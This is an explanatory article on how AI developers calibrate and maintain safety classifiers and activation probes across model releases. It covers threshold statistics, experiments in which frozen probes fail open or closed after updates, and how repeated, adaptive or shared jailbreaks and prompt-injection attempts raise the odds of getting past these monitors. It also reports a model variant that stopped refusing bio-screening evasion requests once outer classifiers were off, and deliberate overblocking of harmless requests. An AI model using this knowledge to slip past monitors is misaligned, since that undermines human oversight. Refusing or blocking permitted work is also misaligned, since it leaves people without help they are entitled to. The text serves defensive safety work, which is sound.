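# Keeping an AI model's safety layer consistent across releases as attacks change

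## What a safety layer is, and four things "consistent" can mean

A safety layer is the collection of classifiers, probes, filters and monitors that a developer runs around a large language model to block, reroute or flag dangerous exchanges. It scores the model's inputs and outputs, and acts when a score is high enough. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use these systems mainly against severe misuse, especially requests for help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. They also train models to refuse such requests, but *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes current refusal training as too fragile to rely on alone.

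Models change quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed less than eleven weeks later, on November 17, according to the *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. At each release, the developer has to decide whether to keep the old safety layer, retune it or build a new one, and the people trying to get past it may also have changed since the last release.

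### One request through a deployed system

Suppose a user asks GPT-6 Astra to turn a flaw in server software into a working attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes the checks applied to such a request.

A small, fast classifier checks only whether the messages are about a sensitive topic, which for OpenAI means cybersecurity or biology and chemistry. The system marks this conversation for closer inspection, but it would not mark one about cooking.

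The model can then refuse the request itself, because OpenAI trained it to refuse requests of this kind. This trained refusal is not part of the safety layer in the sense used here, because it is part of the model and is replaced along with it at the next release. OpenAI trains biological refusals separately from the classifiers so that the same attack is less likely to defeat both. But having two defences also means that one can hide a fault in the other. SecureBio tested variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared one underlying model and differed in their safeguards. With the outer biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests about evading biological screening, whereas earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused under the same conditions. Every variant with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so a tester who saw only the complete system would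 have missed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request on the task.

If the model begins to answer, the output checks apply. A slower, more thorough model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, classifies the response using a written taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the category is high-risk. For riskier uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If these flag a problem, the system pauses the response, runs a separate check, and then blocks the response or lets it continue.

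Blocking is only one possible action. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes adding instructions to the model's prompt mid-conversation to steer the answer away from harm. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it chose to have flagged requests on several topics fall back to a less capable model.

Some of the safety layer's work happens after the exchange is over. OpenAI may send accounts that reach a set level of risk to deeper automated review and sometimes to human reviewers, who can tighten the blocking on an account or close it. Anthropic summarizes interactions and searches the summaries for abuse that is visible only across many of them. With Fable 5, Anthropic also began to require 30-day retention of all traffic on models of that class, partly to find new attacks and attacks spread over many requests. Offline review comes too late to stop the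 exchange it examines, but it is one of the few ways a developer can learn that the earlier checks missed something.

### Text classifiers and probes

The checks take different inputs. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes text monitors from activation monitors. A text monitor is a second language model that reads the text going into and out of the protected model. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) while producing its answer.

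The simplest probe is linear. For each token *j* the model produces a list of numbers *x*ⱼ. The probe holds a list of weights *w* of the same length, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and averages the result over all *n* tokens:

score = σ( b + (1/n) Σⱼ w · xⱼ )

Here *b* is a constant and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets *w* and *b* so that harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. The system intervenes when the score passes a threshold.

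Probes are popular because they are cheap. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every exchange with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of the service, while a probe reuses numbers the model has already computed. Probes alone have tended to be less accurate than language-model classifiers, and developers often combine the two. Kramár and colleagues used a probe for the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, under a tenth of the total, to a language model. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. The accuracy gap may be closing. Alfano and colleagues, at the company Reflection AI, built a probe of about 350,000 parameters for the company's Beam model. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test data, compared with 72.7% for a text monitor built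 on Kimi K3.

Replacing the model affects probes much more than text classifiers. A text classifier on the input side is unaffected, because a user's words are the same whichever model receives them. On the output side, the new model's phrasing may shift a text classifier's scores somewhat, but the text is still in a language the classifier was trained to read. A probe takes its whole input from the model's activations, and its weights were fitted to those of the old model. Nothing guarantees that the number in a given position plays the same role in the new one. If the new model's lists of activations have a different length, the old probe cannot run at all. OpenAI therefore trains and tunes its activation classifiers "separately for each model".

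### Scores, thresholds and attackers

To introduce the measures, suppose that a safety layer receives 1,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones. It scores each request on an open-ended scale and acts on every request that scores at or above a threshold.

| Threshold | Harmless requests flagged | False-positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 9 of 10 | 90% |
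| 90 | 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| 110 | 2 of 1,000 | 0.2% | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the layer flags, and the detection rate is the share of harmful requests that it flags. These two rates, measured at the threshold in use, are the layer's operating point. A developer who picks a threshold of 90 because the layer then flags 1% of harmless requests has calibrated the layer to a false-positive rate of 1%.

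Researchers often report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The example contains 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 such pairs; if the harmful request scores higher in 9,700 of them, the AUROC is 0.97. The calculation does not use the threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) points out that an update that moves every score by the same amount therefore leaves the AUROC unchanged but can still push harmless requests over the threshold.

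Suppose a new model raises every score by 20 points and the developer leaves the threshold at 90. The layer now behaves as it used to at 70, and blocks 50 harmless requests instead of 10. In Shire and Kim's terms it has failed closed, because its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts it flags, has at least doubled. If every score drops by 20 instead, the layer behaves as it used to at 110. It blocks fewer harmless requests, but the number of harmful requests that get through rises from three to six. Shire and Kim say that a layer fails open when its false-positive rate falls to half or less. The AUROC is still 0.97 in both cases.

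Nearly all traffic to a live service is harmless, so the developer can get a fair estimate of the false-positive rate from a sample of ordinary requests. The developer can't fill in the harmful columns of this table the same way, because harmful requests that slip through carry no label. The developer has to estimate the detection rate from tests with known attacks, and that estimate holds in use only as far as real attacks resemble the tests.

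How far they do depends on adversarial exposure: how many attacks a deployed model meets, how skilled and persistent the attackers are, and what a success is worth to them. If a single attempt has a 1% chance of getting through and attempts are independent, ten attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a hundred have about 63%. Real attackers learn from their failures, which raises the true figure, though account bans may cut their attempts short. OpenAI accounts for persistence in one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it runs without the model's outer safeguards. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

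A safety layer is under-calibrated when it catches a smaller share of attacks than its owner believes or needs. The owner can be wrong about the share because scores have moved, as in the downward shift above, or because the attacks used in testing were easier than the real ones. The owner can also be right about the share but come to need a higher one. A 70% catch rate may be acceptable when a successful attack gives the attacker little, but far too low when it gives them a working exploit for critical software.

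### What a developer can hold constant

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* described the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for earlier models in the series. A phrase like this can mean at least four things.

In the most literal sense, a safety layer is consistent if the new model is wrapped in the same classifier, with the same weights and threshold. This is easy to verify by comparing the files. But it is only weak evidence that behaviour is consistent, because the same threshold can produce any row of the table once the scores change.

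A developer can instead fix the false-positive rate and move the threshold as needed to keep it there, so users meet about as many needless blocks as before. The rate depends on which harmless traffic is used to measure it. Alfano and colleagues set their 5% limit on harmless conversations chosen to be difficult. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions, but that is a share of all sessions and includes correct triggers, so the two figures are not comparable. A developer who switches from one kind of traffic to the other between releases has not kept the rate constant, even if the reported percentage stays the same.

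Consistency can also mean keeping the same written rules on what the layer blocks. These rules can be separate from the classifier. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two open models that receive the policy as text each time they run, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. Models given the same policies can still make different decisions. In one of the report's tests, a model scored a point only if it labeled an item correctly under all of several policies. The larger open model did this for 46.3% of items, OpenAI's internal safety reasoner for 52.2%, and the general-purpose gpt-5-thinking for 43.2%.

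Finally, a developer can try to hold the remaining risk of harm constant and let everything else vary. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, takes this form. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model of High capability until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", and the commitment fixes no particular classifier or threshold. In rough terms the remaining risk is a product:

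expected harm = number of attacks × share that get through × harm per success

The developer has real control only over the middle term, and even that depends partly on the attackers' skill.

Keeping the machinery fixed can therefore raise the risk. If ten harmful requests a day reach the old model, the layer from the table, with its threshold at 90, catches seven and misses three. Once people learn that the new model can carry out attacks that the old one could not, a hundred harmful requests a day might arrive, from more skilled people. If the layer catches 40% of these, sixty get through, twenty times as many as before, and each may do more damage. The classifier, threshold and rules are the same, and so is everything the developer routinely measures on harmless traffic, including the 1% false-positive rate.

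Anthropic faced a version of this choice in biology. For years it had blocked a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced actors might seek the model's help and models had become better at real scientific work. It widened the rules to cover most requests in biology and chemistry. If it had kept the old rules, they would have matched those of earlier releases, but the layer would probably have been less safe.

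### The case for consistency and the case for change

Keeping a safety layer unchanged has practical value. Test results are comparable only when the conditions around them stay the same, and OpenAI cautions in the GPT-6 Astra card that readers should generally not compare its scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets keep changing. Users also benefit when the boundary between allowed and blocked requests stays in the same place. This matters most in cybersecurity, where, as Kramár and colleagues note, harmful prompts closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones, so even a small shift in the boundary affects people doing legitimate work.

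Stability also lets old evidence count towards a new release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes testing GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods, and the full card reports no material regressions. This is useful evidence about old attacks, but in the same round of testing OpenAI also searched for new techniques, found further jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and had to add mitigations.

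New attacks are one reason to change the layer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, describes a switch from judging inputs and outputs separately to judging them together, after attackers learned to disguise answers so that they looked harmless on their own. Greater capability is another reason. GPT-6 Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, came with stronger protections than its predecessor.

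The last reason works in the opposite direction. A cautious developer may block some probably harmless requests on purpose, as a safety margin. Anthropic said it had done so with Fable 5 and hoped to narrow the safeguards as soon as it could. Moving the threshold is the quick way to do that, but in the table, moving it from 70 to 90 lets through two more harmful requests along with 40 more harmless ones. To allow those 40 while still blocking the two harmful ones, the developer needs a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests, which means replacing the old one.

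## Theory: what a threshold set on harmless traffic does and does not guarantee

To set a threshold from harmless traffic, a developer picks a tolerable false-positive rate, written α, scores a sample of harmless requests, and places the threshold at the score that only a share α of them exceed. Statisticians call that score the (1 − α) quantile. With α at 1% and a sample of 1,000, it lies about ten places from the top of the sorted list. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the rule for jailbreak detectors in roughly this form:

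T = Q₁₋α { s(x) : x in C }

Here *C* is the harmless calibration sample, *s*(*x*) is the score of request *x*, and *Q* is the quantile. The layer acts on a request when its score exceeds *T*, which gives two rates:

false-positive rate = P( s(x) > T, when x is harmless )

detection rate = P( s(x) > T, when x is an attack )

*T* is calculated from harmless traffic alone, so it fixes the false-positive rate on traffic like the sample, but the detection rate depends on how the attacks score. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of them. If attack scores have the same spread and a mean of 5, the layer catches 99.6% of attacks. It catches 75% if the mean is 3 and 9% if the mean is 1, while the false-positive rate stays at 1%. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore compute a separate detection rate for each family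 of attacks.

A better way of choosing the threshold does not remove this dependence. The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies the test that misses the fewest attacks for a given cap on false positives. That test flags the requests whose probability among attacks is highest relative to their probability among harmless requests, so the developer has to know how attacks are distributed to apply it. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) developed a method that caps false positives for any scoring classifier, but they note that nobody can prove a matching result for missed detections without assumptions about the data.

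The gap can be large in image recognition. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) built a detector for images altered to fool a classifier, and tuned it on harmless images alone. Its AUROC was above 0.99 on two standard attacks and 0.96 on a third. They then ran attacks designed to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, the classifier and detector together withstood only 21% to 23% of these attacks.

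### The finite-sample guarantee

A developer has only a sample of harmless traffic, so the quantile is an estimate. A small correction gives it an exact guarantee. Yun and colleagues sort the *n* harmless scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position

k = ⌈ (n + 1)(1 − α) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 scores and a 1% target, *k* is 991, which leaves nine sample scores above the threshold. Now a new harmless request arrives, making 1,001 scores. If it is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, it lands above the threshold in ten of them, a chance of just under 1%. With fewer than 99 harmless scores, *k* is larger than *n*, and the rule sets an infinite threshold that flags nothing.

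The step about equally likely places assumes exchangeability. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024) defines data as exchangeable if shuffling their order leaves their joint probability unchanged. Here, this means that only chance separates the new harmless request from the ones in the sample. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution, and *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives from it that all places are equally likely. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is poor. A classifier that gave every request a random number would also flag 1% of harmless requests, along with 1% of attacks.

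The guarantee is also an average over possible datasets and new cases, as the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes, so a developer with an unlucky sample can end up with a false-positive rate above the guaranteed level. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and set the threshold for each at the empirical quantile for a 5% cap. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true false-positive rate below 5%.

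Their remedy is to move the threshold up until the chance of breaking the cap is at most a chosen δ. They pick the smallest position *k* for which

Σⱼ₌ₖⁿ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ ≤ δ

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. For 1,000 scores, a 1% cap and δ of 5%, the position rises from 991 to 996. The extra certainty costs some detection. The typical false-positive rate drops to about 0.5%, and in the example where attack scores average 3, detection falls from 75% to roughly 66%. The method also needs a minimum sample: 59 harmless cases for a 5% cap at this δ, and 299 for a 1% cap.

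Keeping a rate close to a target takes far more data than keeping it below a limit. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) gives a planning rule of *n* ≈ 4/(*r*²*p*), where *n* is the number of harmless requests needed, *p* is the target rate and *r* is the relative error the developer will accept. Keeping a 0.1% rate within a quarter of its value takes about 64,000 harmless requests. A developer who wants to compare several thresholds on the same sample needs a bound that covers all of them at once. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) provides such a bound for the false-positive rate of any outlier detector.

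Exchangeability fails when harmless users start asking for different things, or when the calibration scores came from the old model and the live scores come from a new one. Yun and colleagues state that their guarantee does not hold under such shifts, and that the developer needs fresh harmless data from the new setting.

Unnoticed attacks in the calibration sample cause a further error. They tend to score high, which raises the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that contamination usually pushes the false-positive rate below target and reduces power to detect real outliers. If five of the 1,000 "harmless" requests are attacks with the five highest scores, only four of the nine scores above the threshold are harmless. The true false-positive rate is then about 0.5% instead of 1%, which is easy to mistake for an improvement, but the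 layer also lets through attacks that it would have caught with a threshold set on a clean sample.

### Why developers tune on harmless data anyway

Harmless traffic is easier to measure than attacks, and Berlin, who works on security at Cisco, points out that it also stays comparatively stable while attacks change quickly. New attacks are hard to list or label in advance. A threshold tied to the false-positive rate also means the same thing after each retraining, so an operator can block at a 0.1% rate, raise an alert at 1% and escalate at 10%, and keep those settings when the raw scores change.

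Harmless traffic also creates most of the work of running the safety layer. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests and 100 attacks in a day, and its layer has a 0.05% false-positive rate and a 90% detection rate. It flags 5,000 harmless requests and 90 attacks, so under 2% of its flags are attacks. Reviewing them all at five minutes each takes more than 400 hours. At a 1% false-positive rate, the layer would flag 100,000 harmless requests, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be an attack, and the review would take more than 8,000 hours.

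Precision, the share of flags that are real attacks, is a poor target to hold constant because it changes with the number of attacks. If 10,000 attacks arrive instead of 100, the same layer catches 9,000 of them and precision rises to 64%, although the classifier is no better. Partly for this reason, Berlin prefers the false-positive rate as a target. He treats detection as a separate test that a new classifier must pass before release, since one that caught almost nothing could still meet its false-positive target exactly.

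Live traffic is of little use for that separate test. In the example with 100 attacks, the ten that the layer misses are among the almost 10 million requests it lets through. A reviewer who read 10,000 of those requests at random would have about a 1% chance of finding one of the ten.

### A model update that looks like an improvement

The layer in the earlier example has a threshold of 2.326. Harmless scores have a mean of 0 and attack scores a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Its false-positive rate is 1%, its detection rate is 75% and its AUROC is 0.983. A new model then lowers every score by 0.5, and the developer keeps the same threshold.

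A harmless request now has to score 2.826 standard deviations above its mean to exceed the threshold, and only 0.24% do. On 10 million harmless requests, false positives fall from 100,000 to about 24,000, which a dashboard would show as an improvement. But the average attack now scores 2.5, barely above the threshold, and detection falls from 75% to 57%. The AUROC does not change, as with any uniform shift. Shire and Kim recorded a similar drop in one update of a public model, where detection fell from 73.8% to 36.5% while AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973.

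An update can also change how widely the scores spread. Shire and Kim needed both the mean and the standard deviation of harmless scores to explain the changes they measured. The table shows several changes to the same layer, with the threshold left at 2.326.

| Change after the update | False-positive rate | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 0.24% | 57% | 0.983 |
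| Every score shrinks by a fifth towards 0 | 0.18% | 54% | 0.983 |
| Harmless scores spread out, to a deviation of 1.2 | 2.6% | 75% | 0.973 |
| Only attack scores fall, by 0.5 | 1.0% | 57% | 0.961 |
| Every score falls by 0.5 and harmless scores spread out, to a deviation of 1.215 | 1.0% | 57% | 0.972 |

When every score drops by the same amount or shrinks by the same factor, the developer can correct for the change by resetting the threshold on harmless prompts scored by the new model. After a uniform drop of 0.5, for example, a threshold of 1.826 restores both the 1% false-positive rate and the 75% detection rate.

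The last two rows are worse for the developer because the false-positive rate is exactly on target, so nothing appears to need correcting. Resetting the threshold on harmless prompts would leave it where it is. In the final row, the lower mean and wider spread happen to cancel at the threshold, but a developer who plotted all the harmless scores would notice the change. In the other row, only the attack scores fall. The harmless scores are identical before and after, so the developer can detect the loss only by running labelled attacks through the new model.

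### More attacks, and more tries per attack

Even if its detection rate stays constant, a safety layer misses more attacks as the number of attacks grows. At 99% detection, it misses 10 of 1,000 attacks and 1,000 of 100,000. To keep misses at 10 when there are 100,000 attacks, the developer needs a detection rate of 99.99%.

Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags many more harmless requests. In the original example, with attack scores averaging 3, catching 99% of attacks means flagging 25% of harmless requests, and catching 99.99% means flagging 76%. To catch 99.99% while flagging only 1% of harmless requests, the developer would need a classifier that separates the average attack score from the average harmless score by about six standard deviations instead of three.

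Persistence matters as well as volume. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one success in n tries = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 0.5% chance per try, 400 tries succeed at least once with probability 87%. An attacker passes even odds after 139 tries.

Closing accounts reduces *n*, the number of tries an attacker gets. If the developer closes an account after five failed tries, one account gives the attacker a 2.5% chance of success. Someone with 80 accounts still gets 400 tries and an 87% chance of success. The protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts and on whether the developer can link accounts that belong to the same person.

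Tries are also rarely independent, because some requests get through much more easily than others. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests succeed on 5% of tries and the rest never succeed. The average is still 0.5% per try, but the chance of at least one success in 400 tries at a randomly chosen request is now only about 10%, because nearly all of the vulnerable requests get through by then and the others never do.

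The effect of such correlation appears in published figures for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives success rates for one try and for 15 tries against several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for up to 100 tries on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The last column is calculated from the single-try rate with the formula for independent tries.

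| Model | One try | Number of tries | Measured success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula that assumes independent tries overstates the risk in every row, most of all at 100 tries. But 100 tries still raised the attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 more than thirteenfold.

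Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, put this variation into the formula. They give each harmful request its own fixed chance of success per try, and assume that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here called *a* and *b*. The share of requests that an attacker has broken within *N* tries is then

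1 − Γ(a + b) Γ(b + N) / ( Γ(b) Γ(a + b + N) ) ≈ 1 − ( Γ(a + b) / Γ(b) ) N⁻ᵃ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 99.5 the average chance per try is again 0.5%, but 400 tries break 55% of requests instead of 87%. After 4,000 tries the independent formula gives near certainty and this one gives 84%. The parameter *a* sets the pace: when it is 0.5, an attacker has to make four times as many tries to halve the share of requests that still hold.

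Success rates rise with repeated tries at different speeds for different attacks, so a ranking based on single tries can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one attack method was weaker than another on the first try but stronger by the fifteenth. They also used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

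Correlation between attackers makes missed attacks cluster in time. If someone finds and shares a universal jailbreak, one technique that works on most or all dangerous requests, many attacks succeed together. A layer that misses an average of 1,000 attacks in 100,000 may miss very few for months and then several thousand in a week, so the average is a poor estimate of the worst week.

### The rule of three

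If testers attack a layer *n* times and never succeed, they can put an upper limit on the chance of success, but they have not shown that it is zero. If the chance per try is *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 300 failed tries, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, state that the rule assumes independent trials.

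Even when the condition holds, the limit is loose, because an attacker with a 1% success rate per try is still more likely than not to succeed at least once in 100 tries. If the developer wants 95% confidence that an attacker with 400 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the success rate per try has to be below about 0.013%. To show this, testers need more than 23,000 tries without a success, nearly 60 times as many as the attacker will make.

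Testers can learn more from a small sample if they measure how close each attack came to succeeding. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce dangerous information, even if the model usually refused. The risk from a large set of prompts comes mostly from the few with the highest probabilities, and those top probabilities rise in a regular way as the set grows. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest values, after a logarithmic transformation, and extended it to forecast the risk from larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

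Both methods assume that later attacks come from the same source as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt. An attacker who adapts uses each refusal to choose the next attempt, so the chance of success changes between tries. For example, an attacker might have no chance during the first 300 tries, while learning what the layer blocks, and a 5% chance on each try after that. A test that stops at 300 tries records no successes and gives an upper limit of 1% on the success rate, but the later rate is five times that. Counting hours of red-teaming instead of tries does not solve this, because the next attacker may try something the testers never thought of.

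Adaptive attacks account for much of the risk that remains in current models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) ran automated attacks for 7,826 harmful purposes. Fixed disguises almost never worked, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that revised themselves over repeated attempts. A tester who used only fixed disguises could record thousands of failed attacks, apply the rule of three, and report an upper limit on the success rate that is well below what an adaptive attacker would achieve.

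## Experiments that replace the model and keep the safety layer

The score shifts in the previous section were invented examples. Shire and Kim tested how far real updates move a probe's scores. They trained a linear probe on one public model, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and ran it on the model's successor with the probe and threshold unchanged.

### A frozen probe on 16 public updates

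The experiments covered 16 updates to models of up to 9 billion parameters. Two updates were also tested on a second dataset, for a total of 18 test cells, each pairing one update with one dataset.

The probe reads the activations at one of the language model's network layers. Shire and Kim chose the network layer where the probe best separated harmful from harmless prompts on the old model. For each cell, they trained five probes, each on a different random selection of 3,200 prompts from the same 4,000. A few unusual harmless prompts can move the threshold a long way, so they split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one group to set the threshold and another to test it, then averaged the results.

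The first phase has nine cells. Eight replace a base model, trained only to predict text, with the version its developer trained to follow instructions, and one replaces Llama 3 8B with Llama 3.1 8B. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine, so the frozen threshold failed closed. The second phase also has nine cells, covering four new releases of instruction-following models and five single steps of post-training. The threshold failed closed in two of these cells and open in one, and the false-positive rate stayed within a factor of two in the other six. The table shows a selection of cells from both phases.

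| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Detection rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
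| OLMo 2 7B, last post-training step | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The first four rows use a different dataset from the last three, so detection rates can't be compared between the two groups. In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table lists this increase as a factor of 17.4 rather than 15 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions. A service with 10 million harmless requests a day would go from flagging about 100,000 of them to about 1.5 million. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and no other cell's AUROC changed by more.

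This kind of failure most affects harmless prompts that sound dangerous. XSTest, a public test for needless refusals, includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as one asking how to kill a Python process. A probe halfway up the network flagged 5% of them before the same Mistral update and 48% after it.

Detection rose in all ten cells that failed closed, because the update raised the scores of harmful examples as well as harmless ones. The only cell that failed open is in the last row of the table, for an update mentioned in the previous section. That update also changed how the model encodes word position and how far back it attends, and Shire and Kim did not separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the new weights. They caution that one cell cannot show how often updates fail open.

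The two phases differ too much to show that base-to-instruct updates are more dangerous than later ones. In the first phase, both models received the bare prompt, even though instruct models normally receive it inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers around the user's message. In the second phase, the instruct models got their templates, and the probe averaged only over the user's words. The second phase also used one dataset instead of two and five times as many harmless prompts to set the threshold. A written rule fixed its updates in advance, but no such rule survives for the first phase. The probe's reading position alone may matter a great deal. When Shire and Kim had the probe read the last position of the template instead, none of the nine second-phase cells failed closed, and two that had not failed open before now did. They also reselected the network layer for that test,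 so it does not isolate the effect of position.

At a looser target of 5%, five of the 18 cells failed closed and one failed open. Five other cells had failed at the 1% target but did not at 5%. Their false-positive rates rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2 at 1% and 1.6 to 1.8 at 5%. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network made little difference, as seven of the nine first-phase cells still failed closed.

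### A shift and a stretch

Shire and Kim's two-moment model uses both the mean and the spread of the harmless scores. It takes each harmless prompt's old score *x* and predicts its new one as

x̃ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁ / σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores on the old model, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the same two numbers on the new one. Counting the predicted scores at or above the threshold gives a modelled false-positive rate.

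Suppose the probe's scores for harmless prompts have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 2.326. An update then raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2. A harmless prompt that used to score 1.6 now scores 0.5 + 1.6 × 1.2 = 2.42, so the probe flags it. If only the mean had changed, the prompt would score 2.1 and pass.

Shire and Kim recorded their predictions for the second phase before they had any evaluation scores from it. The phase covered nine updates, each read at seven network layers, for a total of 63 cases. The full model's modelled change in the false-positive rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.0% for a model that used only the shift. Many of these cases were easy because the rate barely changed. In the 22 cases where it changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the full model was that accurate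 77.3% of the time and the shift-only model 40.9%.

The two-moment model takes its new mean and spread from the same prompts whose false-positive rate it reproduces, so it can explain a change that has already happened but cannot forecast one. Its success still shows that the updates mostly shifted and rescaled the harmless prompts' scores without reordering them. The activations also kept the information that separates harmful from harmless prompts. When Shire and Kim trained new probes on the updated models, the median gain in AUROC was only 0.002.

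### Finding the failure without labels

A developer who has kept the harmless prompts used for calibration can run them through the new model and estimate its false-positive rate before release. Shire and Kim's check needs only the mean and standard deviation of these prompts' scores before and after the update. It treats both sets of scores as normally distributed and compares the shares above the threshold *T*:

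G = [ 1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁) ] / [ 1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀) ]

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. In the example above, the share over the threshold rises from 1% to 6.4%, so *G* is 6.4. The check raises an alarm when *G* is at least 2 or at most 0.5. To test the check fairly, they calculated *G* on one group of harmless prompts and measured the actual false-positive rate on another.

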